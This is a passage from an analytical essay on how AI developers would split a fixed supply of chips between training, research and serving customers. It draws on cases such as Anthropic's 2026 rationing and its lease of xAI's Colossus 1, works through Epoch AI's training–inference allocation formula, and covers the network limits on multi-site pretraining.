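OpenAI also temporarily limited how many images users could make. Altman didn't say how many chips were moved, but he spoke of borrowing them, which suggests that the researchers got them back. The episode shows that OpenAI could move chips quickly when a new product became popular, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do in an indefinite shortage.

Anthropic handled its own shortage differently a year later. In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of its Claude models used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would hit their limits sooner at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, later explained that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter (Axios' *How Elon grew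 to love Anthropic* (2026)).

The best evidence against this view comes from a severe shortage in which Anthropic's customers got less compute than they wanted and complained in public, although the company could in principle have given them some of its research compute. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

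However, the limits fell mainly on people who would not have paid more for more use. As Heim explains, someone on a flat monthly plan who uses a model ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same. A business that pays per token covers the cost of its use. Anthropic could limit heavy subscribers without losing much revenue immediately, which is compatible with protecting the customers who bring in the most. The shortage was also worst at busy hours, and it is awkward to borrow chips for a few hours each afternoon from a research job that runs day and night.

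OpenAI also cut a product that earned too little for the chips it used. On 24 March 2026 it announced that it would close Sora, the video-generation app it had launched the previous September. The app closed on 26 April, and the closing date for developers who built on it was 24 September (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). Sora cost about $1 million a day to run, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026). If all of that was compute at $2 per chip-hour, it would pay to run about 21,000 H100s around the clock, or just over 1 percent of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

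Sora's users lost their chips, but it is harder to tell who got them. OpenAI said that it wanted to "deliver more efficiently to enterprises and developers", which suggests that they went to other customers. It also told CNN, for *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*, that the Sora research team would continue to work on simulations for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) noted that all the frontier companies were short of chips for both research and commercial work. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) judged that unprofitable products that needed a lot of compute were always going to be cut first as the company prepared for a possible stock-market listing.

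Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has also said that the company has passed up opportunities because it lacked compute. This is hard to count as evidence for either side, because a product that OpenAI never launched has no users who could complain.

In these cases companies took chips first from whatever earned least per chip, whether that was a video app or an unusually heavy subscriber. This supports the idea that the best-paying customers are safe, but not the broader claim that research comes last, since OpenAI borrowed chips from research only briefly and Anthropic kept most of its compute in research.

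### The lease of Colossus 1

The largest known transfer of chips between frontier developers was xAI's lease of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, which Anthropic announced on 6 May 2026. xAI, now the AI laboratory of Elon Musk's SpaceX, had built the site for its Grok models. Epoch AI estimated in May that the site had about 300,000 H100-equivalents, close to half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic was to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of the newer Colossus 2.

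Anthropic said the chips would "directly improve capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers", as quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI's First Memphis Data Center*. Anthropic raised its usage limits at the same time, so the deal ended much of the rationing that had begun in March.

SpaceX needed the money. Its AI segment had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in one quarter, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, while Anthropic's payments would come to $3.75 billion a quarter. The price was high even for a tight market. By June the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs, or $5.27 per GPU-hour. If the roughly 105,000 GPUs outside Colossus 1 were Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s, the rate was roughly $3 per H100-equivalent hour, more than double the price of long contracts the summer before.

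On the face of it, a developer gave up chips it could have trained on because a rival with more customers could earn more from them. That is what the view predicts, and the terms grew more generous over the following months. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared what the two companies told regulators:

| Term | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
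| Most that Anthropic could pay in total | about $45 billion | $120.5 billion |
| Earliest date for either side to give 90 days' notice | about August 2026 | January and March 2027 |

However, SpaceX gave up less than it seems. It had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models, according to Bloomberg reporting described in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Data took too long to travel between the site and two other campuses more than ten miles away, the network was ageing, and the building held several generations of Nvidia chips. In a synchronised training run, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that this matters much less when chips answer separate requests, so the site suited inference better.

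Grok 5 was also in training at another site, Colossus 2, when SpaceX signed the deal, according to the company's prospectus as quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger. SpaceX was planning to enlarge that site to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice xAI's total at the end of 2025, so it could rent out its old chips and still expect a larger training cluster. If its stock of chips had been fixed, SpaceX would have given up about half its compute under the same lease, with nothing to replace it.

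SpaceX told the American securities regulator in June that it could use the leased capacity for its own models if Anthropic left. But its lawyers were arguing that the company did not depend on Anthropic, so they had reason to make other uses sound easy. The short notice period is better evidence that SpaceX valued the chips for its own use. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term, and a company with no further use for its chips would normally want a longer commitment from a customer who paid this well.

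The October terms are harder to explain by faults in one old building. The monthly payment rose almost 2.5-fold, so unless the price per chip rose just as much, Anthropic must be getting a great deal of capacity beyond Colossus 1. Some of that is probably modern hardware of the kind SpaceX trains on. By then, SpaceX's other customers included Google and one it did not name, which agreed in September to pay $1.11 billion a month from December (The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026)). Anthropic alone supplied 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, when the AI unit made its first profit (Stanciuc's *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (2026)).

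Still, a lease moves chips to the company that will pay most for them, and that company can use its whole fleet as it likes. By serving subscribers from Memphis, Anthropic could keep more of its chips at Amazon and Google on research. The lease took chips from a weaker developer, but it may have left the stronger one with more compute for training than it would otherwise have had.

### Chinese developers under export controls

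China is the closest there is to a real case of restricted supply. The United States has barred sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have had to divide the chips they could get between serving users and training models. Their executives have described this choice in different ways.

Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, came closest to stating the view as a rule. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on a call in May 2025 that chips would go first to uses with an immediate return, such as advertising and content recommendation, and next to training language models. He added that Tencent had enough high-end chips in stock to train several more generations of models, so it had not yet had to choose between the two.

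At Alibaba, serving customers seems to have used chips that researchers wanted. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of its Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that meeting delivery commitments used up most of the team's compute, whereas OpenAI could put a great deal of its compute into next-generation research. This is unsurprising, because Alibaba runs a large cloud business with contracts to honour. But Lin was explaining why Chinese models were behind, so he had reason to stress the shortage.

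Smaller developers have been more willing to turn customers away. Z.ai had few customers in early 2025, but demand for its coding subscription later exceeded what its chips could serve, and in January 2026 it cut daily sales of new subscriptions to a fifth of their previous level. This protected existing subscribers but gave up immediate revenue. It is unclear whether Z.ai also moved any research chips to serving.

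DeepSeek did much the same in February 2025, when its R1 model became popular around the world. It stopped letting developers buy more credit for its paid service, and later that month it offered large discounts at night to spread the load. A hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek's research, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's problem was getting chips, not money. A developer in that position has little need of customers to finance its training, so the case for serving them first hardly applies. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, has said less about the matter. Its staff told Reddit users in November 2025 that they trained on H800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, and had fewer of them than American developers had of better chips. They did not describe in that statement how Moonshot divides its chips between training and users.

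The companies with large businesses to run put those first, while the young laboratories rationed their users. The same difference would probably appear in a worldwide freeze. But unlike companies under a complete freeze, Chinese companies have kept adding computing capacity, including Huawei chips, weaker Nvidia models, smuggled hardware and capacity rented abroad. Huawei's chips have been easier to use for inference than for large training runs, so a company can use them to serve users and save its Nvidia chips for training. Under a complete freeze, a company could not get new chips to replace those it used for additional users.

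Chinese developers also have a stronger reason to train than they would if everyone had stopped buying chips, because they compete with American developers whose supply has kept growing. On the other hand, they can learn from foreign models at much less cost than repeating the research, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that other developers' distillation had made up 5 to 7 percent of its revenue, according to a Financial Times report quoted by Willison (2026), which did not name the developers. Chinese developers would have less to copy if all the leaders slowed down together.

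### When every competitor has the same chips as before

The usual reply to this view is that current customers stay only as long as the model is good, so a developer that stopped training would keep its revenue for a few months and then lose it to a competitor with a better product.

Anthropic's recent history supports the reply. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026, then grew by only about 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Claude models were weaker in practice relative to OpenAI's, though seasonal demand and customers' objections to how Anthropic retained their data may also have contributed. Anthropic's business plan is to have its models do more and more of the research on their successors, and Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as an admission that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails.

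But poor service also drives customers away. Alderson describes how people switched to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and other alternatives when Anthropic tightened its limits in the spring. This put more strain on those services. A developer that rations users to protect its research is relying on those who leave to come back.

Under a freeze, customers would find it harder to leave in either case. Suppose two developers each serve users with 100,000 chips, all of them busy, and one releases a better model. Many of the other's customers would like to switch, but the developer with the better model has no spare chips to serve them. It can raise its price until demand fits its capacity, and customers who won't pay that price stay where they are. The developer with the worse model keeps its chips busy but earns less from each. It loses much less business than it would if its rival could buy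 another 100,000 chips.

So a freeze weakens the reply, but the owner of a better model could still charge more for every chip-hour and use the extra income to rent chips from others, including the many outside the leading developers' fleets. If the price difference were large enough, the weaker developer would earn more by renting out its chips than by serving users itself. SpaceX's lease to Anthropic roughly followed that pattern, even in a year when both could still buy chips. A developer that gave up training to keep serving its customers could end up renting its chips to one that had kept training.

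The developers would all save money if they agreed to stop training and use all their chips to serve customers. But each would gain by breaking the agreement to train a new model, and the others would have trouble noticing before the model came out. The public learned how Anthropic divided its compute over a half-year only because the company was selling shares. Without some way to check, every developer would have to assume that its rivals were still training.

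That gives each of them a reason to keep doing research, but not necessarily to make its largest run larger. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the alternative in a November 2026 video for investors, which Willison transcribed. Anthropic looks for discoveries that let it get the same result from fewer chips, which Brown calls compute multipliers. A fourfold multiplier reduces the compute needed to train a given model from 100 units to 25. The company can still use all 100 units and get a better model, or it can train the same model and have 75 units left over.

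In Brown's account, developers are attracted by the better model. But a developer that could buy no more chips and had customers waiting might well prefer the 75 units. It would use the savings to serve more people, and it would keep running experiments because they would be its only source of additional capacity. Its models would keep improving, but its final training runs would stay about the same size or shrink.

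## The view that training and serving would settle at similar shares

Training and serving compete for chips, but one can also partly replace the other. A developer that uses more computing for training can get a model that needs less computing to give an answer of the same quality, and can then serve the same customers with fewer chips. With a fixed stock, the developer would look for the split that gets the most out of its chips. On this third view, that split gives training and serving similar shares, so developers would not move many chips between the two if deliveries stopped.

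The idea comes from Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* (2024). Sam Altman had said that OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on about 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. Training one model therefore took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens, which was close to OpenAI's yearly output. Epoch AI began by asking why the two amounts were so similar.

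### Why the cheapest mix is close to even

In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson reviewed the known techniques for trading training compute for inference compute, or the reverse. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut one by about a factor of ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Epoch AI simplified this to an even exchange. Suppose a developer uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ operations) for training and 100 for inference. If it uses 10 for training instead, it needs only 10 for inference, and its total falls from 101 to 20 with no loss of quality.

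The general rule allows for uneven exchanges. Let T be training compute and I inference compute, and suppose that β orders of magnitude of extra training replace α orders of magnitude of inference. Starting from any mix of T and I, the developer can then move to other mixes of the same quality:

training = T × 10^(βt)

inference = I × 10^(−αt)

Here t measures how far it moves towards training. If the starting mix is already the cheapest, a tiny move either way must leave the total unchanged. Differentiating the total at t = 0 and setting the result to zero gives

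αI = βT

so training's share of the total, T/(T + I), is α/(α + β). This is a minimum because the total curves upwards on both sides. Put another way, a small step adds β percent to the training bill and takes α percent off the inference bill, and it is worth taking as long as the saving is larger.

Epoch AI's example has 300 zettaFLOP to divide, with α = 2 and β = 1, which means that a tenfold increase in training improves quality as much as a hundredfold increase in inference. If the developer starts with 150 for each, it can raise training by 0.1 orders of magnitude to 189 and cut inference by 0.2 orders of magnitude to 95. Quality stays the same, but the total falls to 283, saving 17 zettaFLOP. If the developer starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same step brings them to 252 and 63, which raises the total to 315, and the opposite step raises it to 317. No move from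 200 and 100 saves compute, which matches the formula, since it gives training a share of 2/(2 + 1), or two thirds.

The even split in that example wasted less than 6 percent of the compute, which is typical. When α and β are equal, a developer that puts 75 percent of its compute into one use does as well as one that splits 13 percent less compute evenly. Putting 90 percent into one use is equivalent to losing 40 percent of the compute. The argument is therefore strong evidence against extreme splits but only weak evidence that the split would be exactly half. A developer with another reason to put 70 percent of its compute into training would lose little by doing so.

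### From a budget to a fixed stock

In Epoch AI's analysis, the developer chooses a level of quality and then spends as little as possible to reach it. With a fixed stock, the developer cannot choose the total amount of compute, so it tries to get the most output from the chips it has. Epoch AI gave the mathematics for this case in a later article on the economics of training a model once and running many copies. In that article, output is proportional to I × T^c, where c = α/β. Doubling inference compute doubles the number of copies, and more training makes each copy more productive. With T + I fixed, output is greatest when T = cI, the same rule as before.

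The rule also works in chip-hours, the useful unit here. If α = β and an operation takes more chip time in serving than in training, the developer should still split chip time equally between the two, even though serving will then perform fewer operations.

The total to divide is the number of chips multiplied by the time until the next model replaces the current one. A developer that devotes half of this chip time to training and replaces its model every two months can use the equivalent of 30 days of its whole fleet to train each new model. If it replaces its model every six months, it can use 90 days. So a model that stays in service longer justifies more training, although training's share of the chips stays the same. But if the developer had to fit those 90 days of whole-fleet use into a 90-day run, it would have no chips left to serve customers during the run. It would have to settle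 for a smaller run or start using part of the fleet for the new model much earlier.

If the view is right, a freeze would do little to change how a developer like OpenAI divides its compute, which was already split about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. The freeze would stop both halves from growing, but the developer would have no reason to move much compute from one to the other.

### Which techniques free serving chips

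Some techniques for trading off training and inference compute use more training compute to reduce the compute needed for inference. Others do the reverse, so a developer that relied on them would need more chips for serving.

The most general way to reduce inference compute is to train a smaller model on more data. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter in inference and six in training, so a model half the size needs about half the compute per token. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a given amount of training compute produced the best model at about 20 training tokens per parameter, now called the Chinchilla ratio after their model. Training a smaller model well past that ratio is called overtraining. It takes more training compute than necessary to reach a given quality, but every later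 answer takes less compute.

The best balance between model size and training data depends on how much use the developer expects. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), by Sardana, Doubov and Frankle, adds expected use to the Chinchilla calculation. If a developer expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer takes 17 percent less total compute for training and serving than an equally good 13-billion-parameter model. A larger training run therefore doesn't have to produce a model that is expensive to serve, as GPT-4.5 was, because the developer can use the extra compute to train on more data instead of making the model larger.

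Developers can also free serving chips through distillation, which uses their strongest model to train a smaller one. Pruning, which removes the parts of a model that contribute least, has a similar effect. Another option is to train a model to reason more briefly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of Anthropic making its Claude models' reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The paper also warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that benchmarks tend to overstate their abilities.

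Repeated sampling and longer reasoning shift work in the other direction, from training to serving. In repeated sampling, a model tries a problem many times and the developer keeps the best attempt. This can make up for a weaker model, but it multiplies the computation each request needs. A developer could free up training chips this way, but its serving chips would handle fewer requests.

### How good the exchange rate is

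Several measurements of the exchange rate have appeared since 2024, and the formula turns each of them into a share for training.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026) compares reasoning models whose training compute differed about tenfold on a set of difficult science questions. Ruiloba Portilla did the study on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. To reach the same score, the models with less training compute needed 1.6 million tokens and the others about 111,000. Ruiloba Portilla puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

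These figures are in tokens, though, and a smaller model uses less compute per token. If the models with a tenth of the training compute were also about a third of the size, as the Chinchilla ratio implies, they needed only four or five times as much inference compute. The best share for training would then be about 40 percent instead of 54.

Reinforcement learning seems to substitute for inference less efficiently than pretraining does. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. A hundred times more inference raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. By that measure, a developer needs 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match a hundredfold increase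 in inference.

Epoch AI replied that this was weak evidence, because OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes and the charts had few data points. It also pointed to a smaller experiment in which one reinforcement-learning method improved scores more than twice as fast as another. Doubling the slope for reinforcement learning would be enough to make an even split with inference the best one again.

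| What the developer trades | Extra training (orders of magnitude) | Inference it replaces (orders of magnitude) | Best share for training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 37% | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Pruning | about 1 | about 1 | 50% | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Repeated sampling, costly to check | 1 | 1.45 | 59% | Villalobos and Atkinson |
| Repeated sampling, cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 67% | Villalobos and Atkinson |
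| Longer reasoning, counted in tokens | 1 | 1.2 | 54% | Ruiloba Portilla |
| Reinforcement learning against longer reasoning | 2 | 1 | 33% | Ord |

The shares come from applying the formula to each source's figures. Villalobos and Atkinson's figures cover the largest range over which each trade works, so the ratio is an average over that range. Ord's row leaves out pretraining.

All the shares lie between a third and two thirds. This is good support for the weak form of the view, that neither use gets ten times as much as the other. A split that uneven would require α to be more than ten times β or less than a tenth of it, and none of these measurements is close to either ratio.

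### Scaling laws that count inference

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many small training runs, that predict a model's performance from its size and data. Until recently, most left out inference or assumed one attempt per question. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) added the number of attempts to the formula. They gave every model the same inference budget, so a model a tenth of the size could make ten times as many attempts. They counted a question as solved if any attempt was right.

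The researchers fitted their formulas to 106 models, including 21 they had overtrained for the purpose. Small models trained for much longer than the Chinchilla ratio recommends did better on all eight tasks. On simple reasoning questions, for instance, a model with 37 million parameters solved 58 percent, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 901 million, solved 18 percent. Both had the same training compute, but the inference budget allowed about 27 attempts by the small model and one by the large one. After further training on three of the tasks, the best amount of overtraining was somewhat smaller, but the overtrained models still did better.

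For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, overtraining and repeated sampling therefore work well together. The developer can plan for many attempts from the start and train a model small enough to run that many. But Roberts and colleagues set the training and inference budgets separately, so they did not calculate how to divide chips between the two. All their models had under a billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. They also counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, which assumes that someone can tell which attempt is right. That is easy for a program with automatic tests but hard for most business writing.

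Theoretical work supports that last reservation. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a scorer picks the best of many attempts. In that model, extra inference was a better use of compute than extra training when the scorer was good and the task easy, but its advantage faded as tasks got harder. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) divides one fixed budget between training and repeated attempts, which is closer to the case of a fixed stock of chips. Because more training also makes each attempt more likely to succeed, the best split has more training than a fixed exchange rate between training and inference would imply. This effect stops once further training no longer changes how quickly extra attempts improve results.

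Epoch AI's later work did not arrive at an even split either. Its economic model *GATE* (2025) keeps the trade between training and serving compute but limits most techniques to one or two orders of magnitude. In the model, an imaginary planner divides compute to maximise the value of consumption over time. The planner puts 90 percent into training in 2024 and 70 percent in 2028, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), presumably because the benefits of better models last for many years. The same source cites a much lower forecast by Dean, in which training takes 40 percent of compute through 2026 and 20 percent by the end of 2027. The two forecasts may not count the same things as training, but the gap between them shows how much the split depends on assumptions other than the exchange rate.

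### Where the trade runs out

Epoch AI pointed out this view's main weakness in 2024, when it wrote that the known ways of using more training to reduce inference compute might "run out of steam". A developer could overtrain and distil as far as those techniques go and still use most of its compute for inference. More training would then not free any more chips from serving, and the formula would no longer apply.

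Developers may already have used up much of this room. Ruiloba Portilla found that models had been roughly halving in size relative to the Chinchilla optimum every 15 months, and cited an estimate by de Vries that the smallest practical size is around 30 percent of the optimum. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, made a rough calculation for a current frontier model, assuming that developers spend roughly equal amounts on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. A model that serves 50 million tokens a second for two months produces about 200 trillion tokens, and on that assumption its training data should be of a similar size. With 100 billion parameters active for each token, the Chinchilla ratio would call for only 2 trillion.

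That is 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, so the model is about a tenth of the optimal size for its training compute, well past de Vries's limit. Pope was guessing at the inputs, and the total number of parameters may be much larger than the number active for each token. But if the estimate is roughly right, a developer in a freeze could not rely on further overtraining to free many more chips.

There is also a limit to how much extra inference can make up for less training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher at every level of inference. The tradeoff also varied by task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model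 gained more. A developer whose customers bring it hard problems would therefore find it difficult to replace training with longer reasoning.

### What the formula leaves out

Epoch AI's formula counts only the compute that goes into a model as training, so it leaves out experiments. By Denain and Wu's estimate, final training runs took only about a fifth of what OpenAI spent on those runs and inference in 2024. If experiments count as training, the share was about three quarters. OpenAI's even split in 2025 was between R&D and inference, so it doesn't directly confirm a formula about training runs. A broader formula could include experiments, since they can also save inference by leading to more efficient models. But nobody has measured how much inference compute a given amount of experimentation saves, and the benefit carries over to later models in a way that the benefit of a training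 run does not.

The formula also assumes that a developer knows how much use its model will get, but in practice the developer has to pay for training before it finds out. Pope pointed out that a new model may not be good enough to release, in which case nobody uses it, and that developers should discount their expected inference for that risk. In Pope's simple version, where training and inference costs are inversely proportional, a 50 percent chance of failure makes the best training run about 30 percent smaller.

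Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also puts training's share at about half, but for different reasons. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, he described a developer that pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion, and the other half goes to training, so the developer makes a profit of $50 billion. Amodei called this a toy model and said 50 percent was not exactly Anthropic's target.

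Amodei argues that a developer has to both train and serve models, because it needs revenue to pay for training and better models to keep its customers. He also argues that the returns to training diminish. Raising training from 50 to 70 percent of compute makes the next model's training only 1.4 times larger, and he thinks the extra $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. This argument does not depend on replacing inference with training. It also covers the experiments that Epoch AI's formula omits, because Amodei uses "training" and "research" interchangeably.

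But in Amodei's account, a developer does not really choose the split, because it orders its compute in advance and customers then decide how much of it they use: "It doesn't get determined by you." If demand is lower than expected, the developer has plenty of compute for research but loses money. If demand is higher, it makes more money but "research gets squeezed". Misjudging demand is a serious risk because data centres take one or two years to build. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's example of a company that buys $1 trillion of compute a year, takes in $800 billion and goes bankrupt.

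A freeze would remove the risk of ordering too many new chips, but it would also prevent a developer from correcting an order that was too small. If demand kept growing, serving would take more than half of the compute of the developer Amodei describes, leaving less and less for research. The developer could prevent this by raising prices until customers wanted only the half it meant to give them. So with a fixed stock, it would have more control over the split than Amodei suggests, if it was willing to turn customers away.

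Whether a developer could safely use less than half of its compute for training depends on its rivals, which the formula also ignores. Patel argued that if compute were capped, a developer would earn good margins only as long as its models kept improving. Amodei disagreed and expected three or four developers to remain profitable, as in cloud computing, because their models are good at different things. A developer protected in this way could let training fall well below half before many customers left. By the formula, putting a quarter of its compute into training would reduce the value of that compute by only 13 percent.

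## Whether chips that serve users can join a single training run

The estimate that OpenAI's fleet could support a run five or ten times larger depends on every chip being able to work on that run. This is nearly true for reinforcement learning, because most of the chips in that stage only have to run the model, as they do when they serve users. But in pretraining, a chip is of little use unless it can exchange data with thousands of others every few seconds, and many serving chips are in locations or on networks that don't allow this.

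### What pretraining requires

In pretraining, each group of chips takes a share of a batch of text and works out how the model's weights should change to predict that text better. The groups then combine their results into a single change to the weights and move on to the next batch. Chips update one another several times a second, according to *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

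Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one such run in unusual detail. Reflection, which develops open-weight models, pretrained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, using 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. Each batch held about 50 million tokens, so the run updated the model's weights roughly 470,000 times, or once for every three seconds of productive time.

The chips also exchange intermediate results while they work on a batch, because the model is too large to fit on one chip. Reflection kept the heaviest of this traffic inside racks of 72 chips, where each chip can send about 900 gigabytes a second to its neighbours, compared with 50 gigabytes a second between racks.

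Training also takes more memory than serving. Besides the weights, the chips have to hold a more precise copy of them and a record of recent corrections to them. A full saved state of Beam's pretraining was 7.7 terabytes, while the finished weights are about 1 terabyte, or 0.3 terabytes in their most compressed form.

A single fault can stop the whole run. Reflection's run recovered 103 times, about five times a day, and a typical restart set it back around an hour, including the time the chips took to return to full speed. 77 percent of the run's time went into work that the final model kept. OpenAI's R&D pool of 850,000 H100-equivalents would be some 370,000 GB300s, 60 times as many as Reflection used. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on all of them would break down every five minutes, and Reflection's run typically needed ten minutes just to resume. Reflection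 raised the useful share to 92 percent with fixes late in the run, and larger developers have more practice. Still, a run of that size would need a way to continue while part of it was broken.

Serving has much looser hardware requirements than training. A copy of Beam fits on four or eight chips, depending on how far the developer compresses it, and each copy answers its own requests without communicating with the others. If a chip fails, the developer loses one copy for a while and sends its requests elsewhere. So a developer can put serving chips almost anywhere and mix old chips with new ones.

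### Joining distant sites

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest data centres at the end of 2025, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The estimates of a larger run start from 170,000, a tenth of OpenAI's fleet. With a site as large as New Carlisle to itself, OpenAI could have pretrained on up to about 1.8 times that number without joining sites. A fivefold increase would have needed at least three such sites. Developers have since built larger sites, but their fleets have also grown.

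The links between sites are usually far too slow for ordinary pretraining. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 10 to 200 gigabits a second for the connection between a company's training cluster and a serving cluster in another data centre. By comparison, each of Beam's chips had 400 gigabits a second to itself.

Suppose two sites are training a model with a trillion parameters, and each parameter's correction takes 16 bits. The sites have to send each other 16 trillion bits after every batch, which takes 80 seconds at 200 gigabits a second. If the chips take five seconds to process a batch, they spend 94 percent of their time waiting.

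A developer could lay a faster link. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* described a design for 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected in a ring by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. The sites would train a model of 72 trillion parameters and have about five seconds for each batch. To keep each exchange between sites under a quarter of a second, each stretch of the ring would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centres. Training would take at most 5 percent longer than on a single site.

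On a smaller scale, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between neighbouring data-centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft plans to link its large AI sites for training, so the chips at those sites would be among the easiest to add to a run.

However, Epoch AI was designing sites specifically to share a training run. In a freeze, a developer would have to connect the sites it already had, and getting permission to lay cable across several states could take longer than the run. An agreement to stop AI chip deliveries might still allow sales of network switches, but a war around Taiwan would probably stop those too. A developer that wanted to train across its sites would therefore need to build the network before the freeze.

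It could also make the sites exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model on up to 500 batches. The sites then average their changes and continue from the result. In the trillion-parameter example, they would train for 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, between exchanges, so an 80-second transfer would add only about 3 percent to the training time.

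The averaged model is somewhat worse than one trained in the ordinary way. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. A developer that joined eight equal sites would have eight times the chips of one site but only about 5.3 times the useful compute. If the trend continued, 23 sites would divide compute by about 1.8, and 10,000 by 6. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats the quality of the averaged model as the method's main limitation, but cites evidence that DiLoCo can match ordinary training on the same compute. The loss probably depends heavily on the set-up. Even a loss of a third is acceptable to a developer that would otherwise leave those sites out of the run.

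Public tests of training over the internet have been small. By December 2025, the largest models trained this way had taken between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used in the largest frontier runs. One of them, INTELLECT-1, had 10 billion parameters, and the computers training it worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. The largest active network Epoch AI found had about 1/300 of the training speed of a frontier data centre.

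These projects pool spare computers over ordinary internet connections, so they test the method under difficult conditions. Epoch AI thinks training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, but expects the projects to fall short mainly because they can't gather enough chips. A leading developer already has the chips and much better links, but it would still be trusting its most expensive run to a method that nobody has publicly tried at anything near that size.

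Researchers are working on the remaining problems. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) is about fault-tolerant training, and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) is about training on mixed hardware connected by slow links.

Data movement also limits how many chips can usefully share a run, because more chips have to move more data each second. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that this limits a three-month run to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have performed only a fifth of that in the same time, so the limit would not have constrained a run that used every chip.

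### Mixed, specialised and rented chips

When chips of different ages work closely together, the fast ones wait for the slow ones, which was one of SpaceX's problems at Colossus 1. Speed differences matter less between sites. In the 23-site design, each site gets a share of the batch proportional to its speed, so they all finish at about the same time. A developer could therefore use several generations of chips in one run if it kept each generation together.

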